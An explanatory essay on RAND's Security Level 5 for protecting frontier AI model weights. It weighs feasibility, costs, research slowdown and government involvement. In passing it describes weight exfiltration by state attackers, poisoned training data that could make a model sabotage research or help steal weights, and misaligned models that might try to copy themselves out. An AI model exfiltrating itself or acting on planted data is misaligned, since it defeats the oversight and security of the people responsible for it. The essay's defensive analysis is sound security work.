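# Can AI labs reach Security Level 5? Objections to RAND's "Securing AI Model Weights" and the replies

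## What is Security Level 5, and what did RAND say about reaching it?

Security Level 5, or SL5, is the highest of five levels of protection against the theft of an advanced AI model. The American research organisation RAND (2024) defined the levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by Sella Nevo and five co-authors. RAND intended SL5 for systems that must withstand top-priority theft operations by the world's most capable states, and wrote that nobody could reach that level yet. Since then, people have disputed whether frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, can reach SL5 at all, what it would cost, and whose help they would need.

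### What a thief would gain

The weights of a model are the numbers it learns in training. They determine how the model turns an input into an output, and anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines. RAND focused on the weights because they embody nearly everything expensive about a model: the computing time, the training data and the improvements in method. According to figures RAND quoted in 2024, training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words. At that rate, the money spent training GPT-4 would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These prices are old, but the argument depends only on training a model being far more expensive than running it.

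A developer also loses control over a stolen model. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo pointed out that a developer cannot monitor a copy running elsewhere and that a thief can train away its guardrails. Rodriguez asked whether a stolen model would soon be out of date anyway. Nevo thought this mattered for competition between countries, though even there a theft might save the attacker years. It mattered much less for misuse, since a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer releases a better one.

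RAND also had a practical reason for focusing on weights. A model's architecture, the plan of its structure, is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many employees need to know it. The weights of frontier models already took up terabytes in 2024, which makes copying them easier to notice or block, and few jobs require reading them in full. Even so, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral, RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, perhaps two, of a model that was then among the best in the world.

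### How RAND built its scale

"Securing AI Model Weights" draws on interviews with 32 experts (its conclusion gives the total as 31): six government national security staff who specialise in information security, six prominent people from the information security industry, eight senior security staff and six other senior staff from frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier labs, and two specialists in insider threats. More than half worked or had worked for frontier AI companies, the kind of company that would have to carry out the measures.

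From these interviews and from published sources the authors compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning techniques that bring a thief closer to the weights. They admitted a technique to the list if they found evidence that someone had used it in the real world, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to uses that were not public. The 38 fall into nine categories:

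- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- nontrivial access to data or networks, such as eavesdropping
- unauthorised physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, which covers the recruitment or coercion of staff

The experts then estimated how feasible each technique was for five classes of attacker. On RAND's scale, a 1 means that a single operation against a single target has at most a 20 percent chance of success, and a 5 means that it has more than an 80 percent chance. For the most capable class of attacker, every technique scored at least 2, and 20 of the 38 scored 5, including all five human intelligence techniques. For the next class down, nine techniques scored 5.

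These numbers are rough. Most experts commented on only a minority of the techniques, and RAND described the result as a "center of mass" of opinion, not an arithmetical average. Except where a technique is aimed at a particular defence, the scores also assume that the target is an average technology company with ordinary protection. They estimate how exposed such a company would be to a determined state, not how well a facility built to resist one would hold up.

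The scores placed each measure against a given technique at the lowest security level whose matching attacker scored above 1 on that technique. The authors then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts, adding spare layers of defence in case some failed. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the method from weights to the ideas behind training and reprinted both scales unchanged. "OC" stands for operational capacity.

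| Attacker class | Rough size of one operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: can likely thwart them |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: can likely thwart most |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but significant access | SL3: can likely thwart them |
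| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with varied skills, one year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | SL4: can likely thwart most |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state infrastructure | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most |

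Engineers have since adopted the bottom row as a working assumption. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements on behalf of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. The group wants frontier labs to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes the same adversary, equivalent to about 1,000 people working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, with access that a state has developed over decades. RAND estimates that the leading states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most. Even $1 billion may understate the threat, because such states reuse tools and footholds they have already paid for.

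### What the SL5 benchmark asks for

RAND gave each level a benchmark, which lists the measures RAND estimated to be the minimum for reaching that level. The benchmarks are cumulative, so a lab aiming for SL5 would first have to do everything on the lists for the four lower levels.

Isolation is the first priority at SL5. Except in production use, the lab keeps the weights on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the outside world. Several people must review and approve anything that leaves, whether on a disk or on paper, and no more than 50 gigabytes in total may leave each month. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take 20 months to leave. RAND expected labs to use this network for training and for any research that needs direct access to the weights.

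At SL5, nobody enters the site unsupervised. Guards and routine device inspections go beyond what SL4 requires, and overall protection must match the US government's standard for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information, intelligence that even people with a clearance may see only in part. The lab also provides personal protection for executives and for staff who handle sensitive material.

SL5 strictly limits suppliers. RAND's example is a rule that software and hardware may come only from the lab itself or an extremely reliable source. This is much stricter than SL4, which already calls for an audit of the code in all hardware. Even at SL4, RAND singled out network cards and GPUs (the chips that run AI models) as a particularly large gap.

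SL5 also requires eight independent security layers, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3. Layers count as independent only if the security team believes that each would hold even if an attacker had completely defeated all the others. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, they count the whole system as having failed. SL5 requires this many layers because a state may hold a stock of zero-days (software flaws the vendor does not yet know about), which could defeat some layers without warning.

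RAND also wanted security to take strong priority over keeping the service running. For instance, if a critical fault appeared in the isolated network, engineers would not be allowed to plug in an outside device to diagnose it.

### How strong RAND's claims were

RAND defined each of the four lower levels as a system that "can likely thwart" the matching attackers. It defined SL5 more weakly, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. This definition allows some operations to succeed, and the claim to stop most of them need only be plausible. Some of the experts RAND interviewed would not accept even that claim.

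RAND wrote of the situation in mid-2024, "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." It saw no feasible way to defend an internet-connected system against a capable and determined state with off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice, so somebody had to develop several of the listed measures first. But RAND also wrote that it had left out of the benchmark any solution that required novel research or whose feasibility was unknown. "Not possible" therefore meant that the parts did not yet exist in usable form. RAND gave five years as an example of how long the critical measures might take, and advised starting early on limits to physical bandwidth, special hardware for running models, and isolated networks for training and research.

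RAND says that realising all the SL5 measures "will likely require assistance from the national security community". This refers to assistance rather than control, and it applies to the complete list, so it leaves open how much of the list a company could manage alone. The help described elsewhere in the benchmarks seems fairly modest. At SL4, RAND would like counterintelligence agencies to support the vetting of people with direct access to the weights, "if possible". At SL5, it recommends that developers of tamper-proof hardware seek guidance from national security agencies. RAND does not propose in these passages that a government should run the lab or hold the weights.

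RAND did not say that any particular model needs SL5, either. It wrote that its levels "do not, in and of themselves, imply what security outcomes are required", and that they were not meant to serve as a standard. It also described a lively debate over how far different models need securing, "if at all". RAND's claim was that if a lab wants to stop this class of attacker, it will probably need at least these measures. Someone can therefore think SL5 excessive for the models of 2026 without contradicting the report.

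### The exception for serving customers

An air gap suits training and research, but not a business that serves millions of customers over the internet. RAND made an exception for this kind of business, which it called production use, and said that more research and development was needed before a lab could serve customers and meet SL5 at the same time. This is in slight tension with the statement that the benchmark avoids novel research. It also means that in 2024 the highest security level did not fully cover serving customers, which is how labs earn their money.

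To fill this gap, RAND proposed a machine-learning version of the hardware security module, a sealed device that holds a cryptographic key and uses it on request without releasing it. The authorities that vouch for the identity of websites protect their most sensitive keys in a similar way. RAND's version would hold the weights themselves. It would answer queries and allow limited fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model), but its hardware would have no function for releasing the weights, so even the lab's own staff could not extract them. RAND considered this far more robust than the other approaches in the report, but the device still had to be developed.

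RAND's position had shifted somewhat two years later. Its report *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, contains a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities that run trained models. The design relies on strict partitions, links that physically allow data to flow in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as specified. The report says such centres "can be implemented today using proven technologies". It also concedes that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Because the next step was detailed design and prototyping, the report argues that SL5 can be built for some purposes, which do not include mass-market chatbots, but falls well short of demonstrating it.

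How much the exception matters depends on what a lab wants to protect. Thiergart and colleagues' primary use case is a lab close to automating AI research, whose best model earns more by doing research in-house than by serving customers. Such a lab could keep the model behind the air gap and give up little revenue, while a lab that depends on selling access to its strongest model would lose much of its revenue.

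RAND's own wording gives grounds for three objections. The most radical is that SL5 is infeasible, because no defence can stop a top-priority operation by a leading state. A more common-sense objection is that SL5 would be expensive and slow down research. Finally, some doubt that a private company can meet the benchmark without a state's powers and secrets.

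## Can any defence stop the most capable states?

RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain but disagreed sharply about the highest levels. Some claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation, while others thought the SL3 benchmark was already enough to stop every attacker. If either group is right, SL5 is a waste of money. This disagreement is hard to settle with public evidence, because many of the national security experts told RAND that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

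### The case that nothing would work

In an online exchange, one commenter wanted labs to reach SL5 by the time AI speeds up AI research tenfold. The commenter took SL5 to mean that if China tried to steal the weights, and the attempt was one of its top three cyber operations of the year, it would have an 80 to 90 percent chance of failing over two years. A more pessimistic commenter, who had once worked in formal security, replied that no measures, RAND's or any others, would give even 80 percent protection for two years, short of not creating the model. The pessimist had at first taken "top three" to mean the top priorities of the entire Chinese state. After seeing RAND's definition of OC5, the pessimist softened this view slightly, but still thought it unreasonable to expect a file in regular use to stay safe from such an operation for two years.

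The second commenter gave two reasons. The first was that RAND had left out several standard spying techniques. The second was that organisations that ask for high assurance tend to refuse the measures that would provide it, then adopt a weaker substitute and call it equivalent. The commenter suspected this had already begun in RAND's benchmark, which refers to limiting the external connections of a "completely isolated network". The suspicion has some basis, because RAND allows such connections for uses critical to production, and a network with external connections is not completely isolated.

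RAND itself supplied much of the evidence for pessimism. Its list of organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches includes several US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, American nuclear power plants, Google and Microsoft. In 2017 the press reported a damaging breach at the National Security Agency (NSA) and the leak of many CIA hacking tools. The SolarWinds attackers, who tampered with widely used network software, reached the Pentagon and the US government's cybersecurity agency.

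Air gaps have failed too. According to press reports that RAND cites, the planners of the Stuxnet attack on Iran's uranium enrichment set up several front companies to get one mechanic with a USB stick into the plant. The security firm ESET counted 17 families of malware over a 15-year period that used USB devices to cross air gaps, and suspected a state was behind every one. Many classified networks run automatic tests for accidental contact with the internet, which one expert told RAND happened about 300 times a year.

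These cases show that a determined state can get into networks that other states badly want to protect. We can't infer from them how often such operations fail, because failures rarely make the news. Most of the cases also differ from the theft of a frontier model, because hacking tools and passwords are much smaller than model weights and are easier to get out of a network that limits outgoing data.

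RAND's definition also requires less than the first commenter's figure. It calls for only a plausible claim to thwart most top-priority operations, and it specifies no period or percentage. One can agree with the second commenter about the 80 percent and still accept the definition. But a weaker standard is also worth less to a lab, particularly if several states attack. Suppose, for illustration, that three states each mount one independent operation and that each operation has an 80 percent chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. If each has a 60 percent chance of failing, which still counts as "most", the chance that all three fail is about 22 percent.

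### Slowing the weights on their way out

The main reply to the pessimists is that attackers may get in, but they would still have to copy terabytes of weights out of the building. If the outgoing cables can carry only a little data per second, this would take a long time even for an attacker who controls every computer inside.

For example, copying two terabytes of model weights over an ordinary 10-gigabit-per-second data-centre link would take about 27 minutes. With a cap of one gigabyte a day, it would take about five and a half years.

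That calculation is too favourable to the defender, because a thief may not need the whole file. Models still work fairly well when each weight is stored in only four bits, and a part of some models might be dangerous by itself. RAND therefore advised labs to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size. The table applies this tenfold reduction to the same two-terabyte model.

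| Limit on what leaves | All 2 terabytes | One tenth (200 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| None, on a 10-gigabit link | 27 minutes | Under 3 minutes |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 2,000 days | 200 days |
| 5 percent of the weights' size a year (RAND's example for SL4) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 50 gigabytes a month (RAND's limit for the isolated SL5 network) | 40 months | 4 months |

Four months is not long for an operation that can last several years. Every transfer needs approval, so a thief could not freely use the full allowance, but the arithmetic still suggests that labs should set the cap as a share of the model's size, with a wide margin, rather than as a round number. RAND said that finding the right threshold needed more research.

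A cap works even when nobody notices the attack, but it does not stop someone from walking out with a disk, which is why the benchmark also includes guards and inspections. It also does not protect small secrets, such as training methods or the keys that decrypt the weights. RAND warned that caps may become untenable if much smaller models acquire dangerous abilities.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about output caps. Some thought caps would be incredibly useful and barely disturb legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm it. The experts may have disagreed partly because they were picturing different workplaces. A research network can keep most of its data inside, but a service with millions of customers has to send out a lot of text every day, and a cap tight enough to prevent theft could also keep the service from working normally.

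For that second case, labs could check the outgoing text as well as limit it. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) tested a way to check whether answers are what the model would have produced or whether someone has altered them to smuggle out data. On an open model with 30 billion parameters, their detector cut the rate at which an attacker could smuggle out data to less than 0.5 percent of normal. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would then take over 200 days instead of about one. They describe the additional cost to the provider as minimal.

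This is a strong result for a cheap measure, but an OC5 operation could easily last 200 days, and RAND's tenfold discount would cut the time to 20 days. Rinberg and colleagues present the method mainly as a step from SL3 to SL4 and as a basis for SL5. They also point out that a model stolen over months or years may have lost its value by the time the theft is complete. That helps against a commercial rival but, as Nevo pointed out, helps less against misuse.

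### The design of the SL5 Standard

The draft SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues combines the cap with several other barriers. The outermost is an air gap around the whole network on which a lab develops, trains and internally uses its most sensitive models. The network may span several sites, including offices. Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

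This network contains the weight enclaves, smaller isolated zones that hold every system with direct access to the weights. Training, running the model, fine-tuning and research into its internal workings all happen there. Each enclave must fit within one facility, and no network cable may directly connect two enclaves, a rule that makes training across several sites difficult. Researchers who don't need direct access to the weights work in the wider network.

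An enclave runs only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. Nobody may write and run code interactively there, as researchers normally do. Outside the enclaves, however, Thiergart and colleagues allow AI models to write and run their own experiments in confined environments without a full human review of the code.

Hardware at the edge of the enclave caps how much data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues treat this bandwidth cap as the last barrier if every other defence fails. To save bandwidth, a lab can remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, send out summaries instead of raw results, or have its strongest model write an experiment plan for weaker models outside the enclave to carry out. The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the data the lab needs to send out; otherwise, the lab needs another control.

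The buildings follow the US government's construction rules for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous enclosure, normally without windows. Shielding blocks radio emissions, and special power equipment stops spies from reading signals off the electricity supply. Staff never enter alone, and they pass through a pair of interlocking doors and leave wireless devices outside. These measures protect small secrets, which a bandwidth cap cannot do. According to RAND, many experts consider it infeasible to leak terabytes through stray emissions, but an encryption key is short enough to leak that way.

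The innermost barrier is the accelerator, the GPU or similar chip that runs the model. The lab assumes that an attacker already controls the host, the computer the chip is plugged into. Data therefore arrives encrypted, and the chip decrypts it internally and encrypts it again before sending it out. Chips also encrypt what they send to each other, prove their identity with keys built in at the factory, reject unsigned code, and resist physical tampering. This is a demanding form of confidential computing, which uses hardware to shield data from the host even while the data is in use.

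### What the design still lacks

No chip on the market does all of this. Thiergart and colleagues cite Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which relies on a protected area of the host's main processor to isolate memory and verify code. An attacker who compromises that processor could undermine protections that the accelerator should enforce itself. Commercial threat models also exclude physical attacks, though a state with an agent inside a data centre would have good reason to try one.

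Current chips also don't stop an attacker from combining permitted operations that are harmless alone but leak data together. Thiergart and colleagues see two possible remedies. One is to have the chip's firmware check that operations run in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024. The other is for the lab to merge many operations into larger blocks and verify each block in advance, which avoids waiting for the chip makers but complicates the lab's own software. New hardware features take years to develop, and Thiergart and colleagues list whether suitable chips will be available in time as an open question.

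Hostile data is another problem. An air gap cannot solve it because a lab still has to bring in training data and code from outside. An attacker could plant material in either that later makes a model sabotage research or help steal weights. The draft requires a physically separate holding area, automatic screening, and human review of whatever the screening flags. Thiergart and colleagues say that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers and that only research breakthroughs would fully solve the problem. They also name misaligned models, which might try to copy themselves out, as a kind of insider threat, but have not yet written measures specifically against them.

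The draft also does not set the bandwidth cap. It leaves open whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a leading state, even with several encryption devices in series, and whether private vetting of staff is good enough.

Some of the people behind the original scale see similar gaps. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, including Nevo as a senior author, asked more than 20 leaders and specialists what would do most for AI security. A national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first in importance. Confidential computing ranked fourth, and a tamper-proof module for holding weights, much like the device RAND proposed in 2024, ranked eighth. Both are listed as work still to be done. The pessimists could fairly take the top ranking as partial support, because deterrence would matter less if a defence could stop such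 states by itself.

These gaps don't prove the pessimists right, because most are engineering problems that people know roughly how to approach. The bandwidth cap, for example, doesn't need an exotic chip. But nobody yet knows how to screen hostile data reliably.

### Hacking with AI

RAND set its security levels in mid-2024, when finding a valuable zero-day still took scarce human skill. A state with 50 zero-days is a much stronger opponent than one with two, and can break through software monitoring and a few extra layers of defence. AI that finds flaws quickly gives more attackers a stock that large. It could also give ordinary state operations, and perhaps criminals, some of the abilities RAND reserved for OC5.

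Defenders can use the same AI models to find flaws first, but this helps some systems more than others. A company with millions of lines of constantly changing code and many internet connections has to find and repair flaws everywhere, while an attacker needs only a few. A weight enclave runs a small amount of signed code, which the lab can search thoroughly before installing it. AI-assisted hacking also cannot increase how much data a bandwidth-limited cable can carry. It therefore strengthens the argument for isolation and simple software, and weakens any plan that relies on ordinary networks with more monitoring.

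On 11 June 2026, US Senator Mark Warner told a Senate committee that Mythos, an Anthropic model with tightly restricted access, "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and that it took hours, not weeks. Warner attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command. The Associated Press reported the remark in a story that the Winnipeg Free Press ran as *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

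The statement is second-hand, though some coverage obscured this. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026) attributed the words directly to the NSA chief. A US official confirmed only that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified systems. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, reported that this happened in a red-team test, which is an authorised mock attack. Finding a vulnerability is not the same as breaking in, and red teams often start with privileges that a real attacker would first have to gain. For example, RAND's SL3 benchmark gives testers employee credentials and access to the code.

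More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the government that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to the Winnipeg Free Press. They wanted the government to lift a directive that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's latest models, so they had a reason to play down the danger. Their claim is little comfort to defenders, though, because if other models, including open ones, are about as good, many more attackers can do what Mythos did.

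This matters for SL5 because RAND's benchmark borrows from the protections for classified networks, and Thiergart and colleagues intend to build the full standard on the Pentagon's requirements for classified cloud systems. If Warner's account is roughly right, a lab that only matched classified networks could not plausibly claim to stop most OC5 operations. But RAND never treated those protections as sufficient. They are one item on a long list that RAND expected to correct over time.

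Warner's remark also concerns getting in, whereas the case for SL5 rests largely on how hard it is to get terabytes out. Labs could test that directly. RAND's SL4 benchmark already includes software that runs inside the protected area and keeps trying to send data to the internet, and a team that looks for other ways out. A lab could give a model like Mythos the same task, starting from inside an enclave, and measure how much data it gets past the cap.

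## What would SL5 cost in money and research speed, and is it worth it?

To reach SL5, a lab would have to pay for shielded buildings, special hardware, guards and staff vetting. Its researchers would get less done each day, and competitors that skipped the measures might pull ahead. Only the spending has anything like a public estimate, and that estimate is very rough.

### The price of the buildings

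There seems to be no published estimate of the full cost of SL5. The closest figure comes from Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), which proposes that the US government build full-scale SL5 data centres with private partners. It puts the funding needed at "tens of billions" but does not break the figure down or give the number of sites or chips.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official, told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic would need to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict employees' access to sensitive information. Mehta, who relayed her remarks in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (December 2026), added that these steps could slow model development but did not say how much they would cost.

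Nevo's figure probably covers much more than security. A lab that wants to train frontier models has to pay billions of dollars for a large data centre even without SL5. The cost of SL5 is the difference in price between a secure site and an ordinary one. For a $30 billion secure site, that is $3 billion if the same site with ordinary protection would have cost $27 billion, and $10 billion if it would have cost $20 billion.

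Estimating that difference would require knowing how much shielded construction adds to the cost of a building, what chip makers would charge for security features that few other customers want, how much computing power constant encryption uses, and the wages of guards, vetting staff and testers. Software may be the hardest item to price, because RAND's limits on suppliers cover it too and, according to Nevo, a leading lab's code can run to billions of lines. The lab would have to rewrite much of that code or do without it.

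The cost also depends on which threats the lab wants to stop. Thiergart and colleagues would apply one set of construction rules to prevent the theft of weights and encryption keys, and another, presumably longer, set if the lab also wants to prevent sabotage and the theft of research ideas.

### Slower days for researchers

A researcher normally changes a few lines of code, runs them on a model, looks at the result and tries again. In a weight enclave, staff would have to test and sign the code before each run. If that took an hour, a researcher who now tries twenty small changes in a day would manage about eight.

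Staff would also lose familiar tools. Nobody can download software from the internet onto an air-gapped network, and RAND's SL4 benchmark already restricts devices to a strict list of approved applications. In their benchmarks for protecting research ideas, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rule out AI coding assistants that do not run locally. That restriction would hurt a frontier lab less than most companies, because the lab can run its own assistant inside the network.

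RAND's preference for security over availability also has drawbacks. The lab must not keep a backup way to recover encryption keys, so it cannot recover a key it loses. Because differences in timing can leak information, each run of the model must take the same amount of time, which means delaying quick runs to match slow ones.

At SL4 and SL5, RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would seriously harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Their estimates of how useful, necessary and expensive these measures would be varied widely. The disagreement was narrower among the 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted about protecting research ideas. Some stressed the need for strong security and others stressed its expense, but most accepted both points. They disagreed about whether the benefit would justify the cost for a particular organisation.

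Even people working towards SL5 accept part of the objection. Speaking as co-lead of the SL5 Task Force in the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that dividing up information as strictly as US government programmes do would bring "prohibitive productivity costs", and doubted that frontier engineers would move to the desert to work beside a data centre. The draft SL5 Standard allows offices in cities such as San Francisco to be on the isolated network, so engineers wouldn't have to move. But they couldn't work from home, because anyone using the network must be in a room that meets the standard's construction rules.

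### How many people can reach the weights

Some of RAND's experts insisted that labs could not secure weights without drastically cutting the number of people with authorised access, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

RAND proposes letting people use the weights without being able to copy them. A researcher sends a request through a restricted interface, which runs the model and returns only the result. At SL3 this interface is a small piece of carefully checked software, and at SL4 it also needs special hardware. Many people could then keep working with the model even though very few would have the access needed to copy its weights.

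This works well for people who ask the model questions or test its behaviour, but much less well for people who study or change its internals. Under the draft Standard, fine-tuning and interpretability research, which looks at how a model computes its answers, have to happen inside the enclave. Interpretability researchers often explore by following up whatever looks odd, which is hard to do when someone has to approve their code in advance. Some of them are looking for signs that a model is unsafe, so better protection for the weights could leave a lab with a poorer understanding of its model.

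### Training across several sites

A lab can spread a training run over several data centres if no single site has enough chips or power. Typically, each site works on its own copy of the model, and the sites regularly exchange gradients, the corrections that training makes to the weights. Without compression, a full set of gradients is roughly as large as the weights, so a line fast enough to carry the gradients is also fast enough for an attacker to steal the weights.

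Thiergart and colleagues therefore require that anything too large for the cap leave the enclave on encrypted physical media such as disks. For a two-terabyte model, couriers would have to carry about two terabytes from each site for every exchange. If training updates the weights every 30 seconds, sites that exchange disks once a day would each make 2,880 updates between exchanges, and their copies of the model would diverge.

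Thiergart and colleagues accept that this rule may make training across sites infeasible. They speculate that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, might work with one exchange of disks a day. If it doesn't, the size of a training run at SL5 will depend on how many chips a lab can power in one place.

### Fewer models, and only when needed

A lab could reduce these costs by applying SL5 to only a few models. Under the draft Standard, each lab sets its own capability thresholds, and only models above them need SL5 protection. Older models and most products could stay on their current systems. But a lab close to automating its research would want to use its strongest model all the time, so SL5 would slow its most valuable work.

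A lab may also not know how capable a model is until after training it. Nevo suggests that small pilot facilities, built to run models but not to train them from scratch, could house such a model in an emergency. But a thief may already have copied it by then.

The Task Force wants labs to prepare now so that, if they later decide to adopt SL5, they can activate it within six months. The Institute for Security and Technology, the non-profit that hosts the Task Force, gives a target of three to six months on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The Institute thinks that, without a special effort, automated AI research will probably arrive before SL5 does.

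Nevo argues that having the option to activate SL5 does not by itself slow AI progress. This holds for the daily friction, which begins only when a lab activates SL5, but the argument is much weaker on money, because a lab would have to pay for much of the building and hardware before it knew whether it needed them. Nobody can build shielded facilities or develop new chip features in six months, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that labs must approach chip makers while they are still planning the design.

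Six months is also a long time to remain exposed. A state that expects a lab to activate SL5 has good reason to steal the weights first, and the lab cannot take back a stolen copy.

### What a slowdown would do to a lead

Nobody seems to have measured how much SL5 would slow research, but the size of the slowdown would affect how long the US keeps its lead over China. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) quotes a June 2026 estimate by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, that the US was six to nine months ahead. If SL5 slowed US labs by 10 percent while Chinese labs kept up their pace, the US would lose 1.2 months a year, and a six-month lead would last five years. With a 30 percent slowdown, the same lead would last 20 months.

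But the US could also lose its lead through a theft. The table assumes that stealing the best American weights would eliminate the lead at once. It shows how far SL5 would have to lower the chance of such a theft over two years to make up for the slowdown.

| Slowdown under SL5 | Time lost in two years | Reduction needed with a six-month lead | Reduction needed with a nine-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
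| 10 percent | 2.4 months | 40 percentage points | 27 percentage points |
| 20 percent | 4.8 months | 80 percentage points | 53 percentage points |
| 30 percent | 7.2 months | Impossible | 80 percentage points |

These figures leave out the harm a thief could do with the model, and including it would strengthen the case for SL5. They also probably overstate SL5's benefit by treating one stolen model as worth the entire lead, since the thief wouldn't get all the methods for building the next one. Even with these limits, the case for SL5 seems to depend heavily on how much it slows research. A lab that could keep the slowdown to a few percent would have a strong case even if the buildings were expensive, but at 30 percent it would need a reason other than staying ahead.

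### What a rival could get anyway

A critic can object that rivals have easier ways to catch up than stealing weights, such as distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. RAND treats distillation as a separate route that strong protection elsewhere does not close. For example, an air gap around the weights won't stop a paying customer from collecting answers. An air gap does help if the lab uses the model only internally, and Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the things SL5 should protect for this reason. Distillation is therefore a good argument against spending heavily to protect the weights of a widely sold model, but a poor one against protecting an internal model. Even for a widely sold model, the argument is limited because a distilled copy usually has only some of the original's abilities.

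Leaked research ideas are a more serious problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a model that costs $1 billion in computing to train today would cost $125 million in two years. Stolen methods, unlike stolen weights, can also be used in every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some ideas, in some respects, more valuable than any single model. Yet such an idea may fit into a few lines of code or a half-hour phone call, so no bandwidth cap can stop it from leaking.

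Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also make stolen weights less valuable. Thiergart noted in 2025 that China seemed to be releasing most of its models this way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recount that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, produced models that competed with leading American ones on several tests with about a tenth of the computing and budget. The saving may be smaller than it looks, because DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million covers only the final training run, and analysts put its spending on servers at around $1.6 billion.

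If a rival can download a model nearly as good as the stolen one within months, the theft saves it only those months, and how many is uncertain. According to Axios, Stanford's AI Index finds that Chinese models have largely erased the American lead in quality, but others reply that benchmark scores do not show that China has solved its problems with computing and infrastructure. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, thought it quite possible that the Chinese had very good models they had not released.

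Defenders of SL5 can answer that weights are easier to guard than ideas, which are spread across code, documents and people's heads. A thief who steals the weights gets all the model's abilities immediately, whereas a training method is of little use without chips, data and engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also build their protection for ideas on top of protection for weights, and point out that weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them.

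This answer is weaker at SL5 than at the levels below, because SL5 is meant to stop the states best able to exploit stolen ideas. A terrorist group could do a great deal with a finished model but little with a training method, whereas China could use both. The answer still has some force, because even a powerful state may be short of chips, and stealing a finished model would save it the computing needed for training. The stolen model could also leak again, to people who could not have stolen it themselves.

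Thiergart gave a different reason for SL5, which would hold even if China had already caught up. Once AI models do much of AI research, each country gains more from sabotaging the other's models, and a lab that lost days or weeks at that stage might never recover. Isolation and signed code help against sabotage, but a cap on outgoing data does not. A lab persuaded by this argument would need a somewhat different, and probably more expensive, SL5 than one that only wanted to stop people from copying its weights.

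Much of the benefit of SL5 would go to people outside the lab. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state planting a backdoor in an AI system for use in wartime, which would not affect the company's profits in peacetime. A lab that considered only its own interests could reasonably decide against SL5 even if the country as a whole would be better off with it.

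## Can companies do it alone, or must government take part?

Both leading American labs are a long way from SL5. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level at which a lab should be able to stop criminal gangs and insiders, but not states. Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify the story. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives frontier companies in general roughly the same rating.

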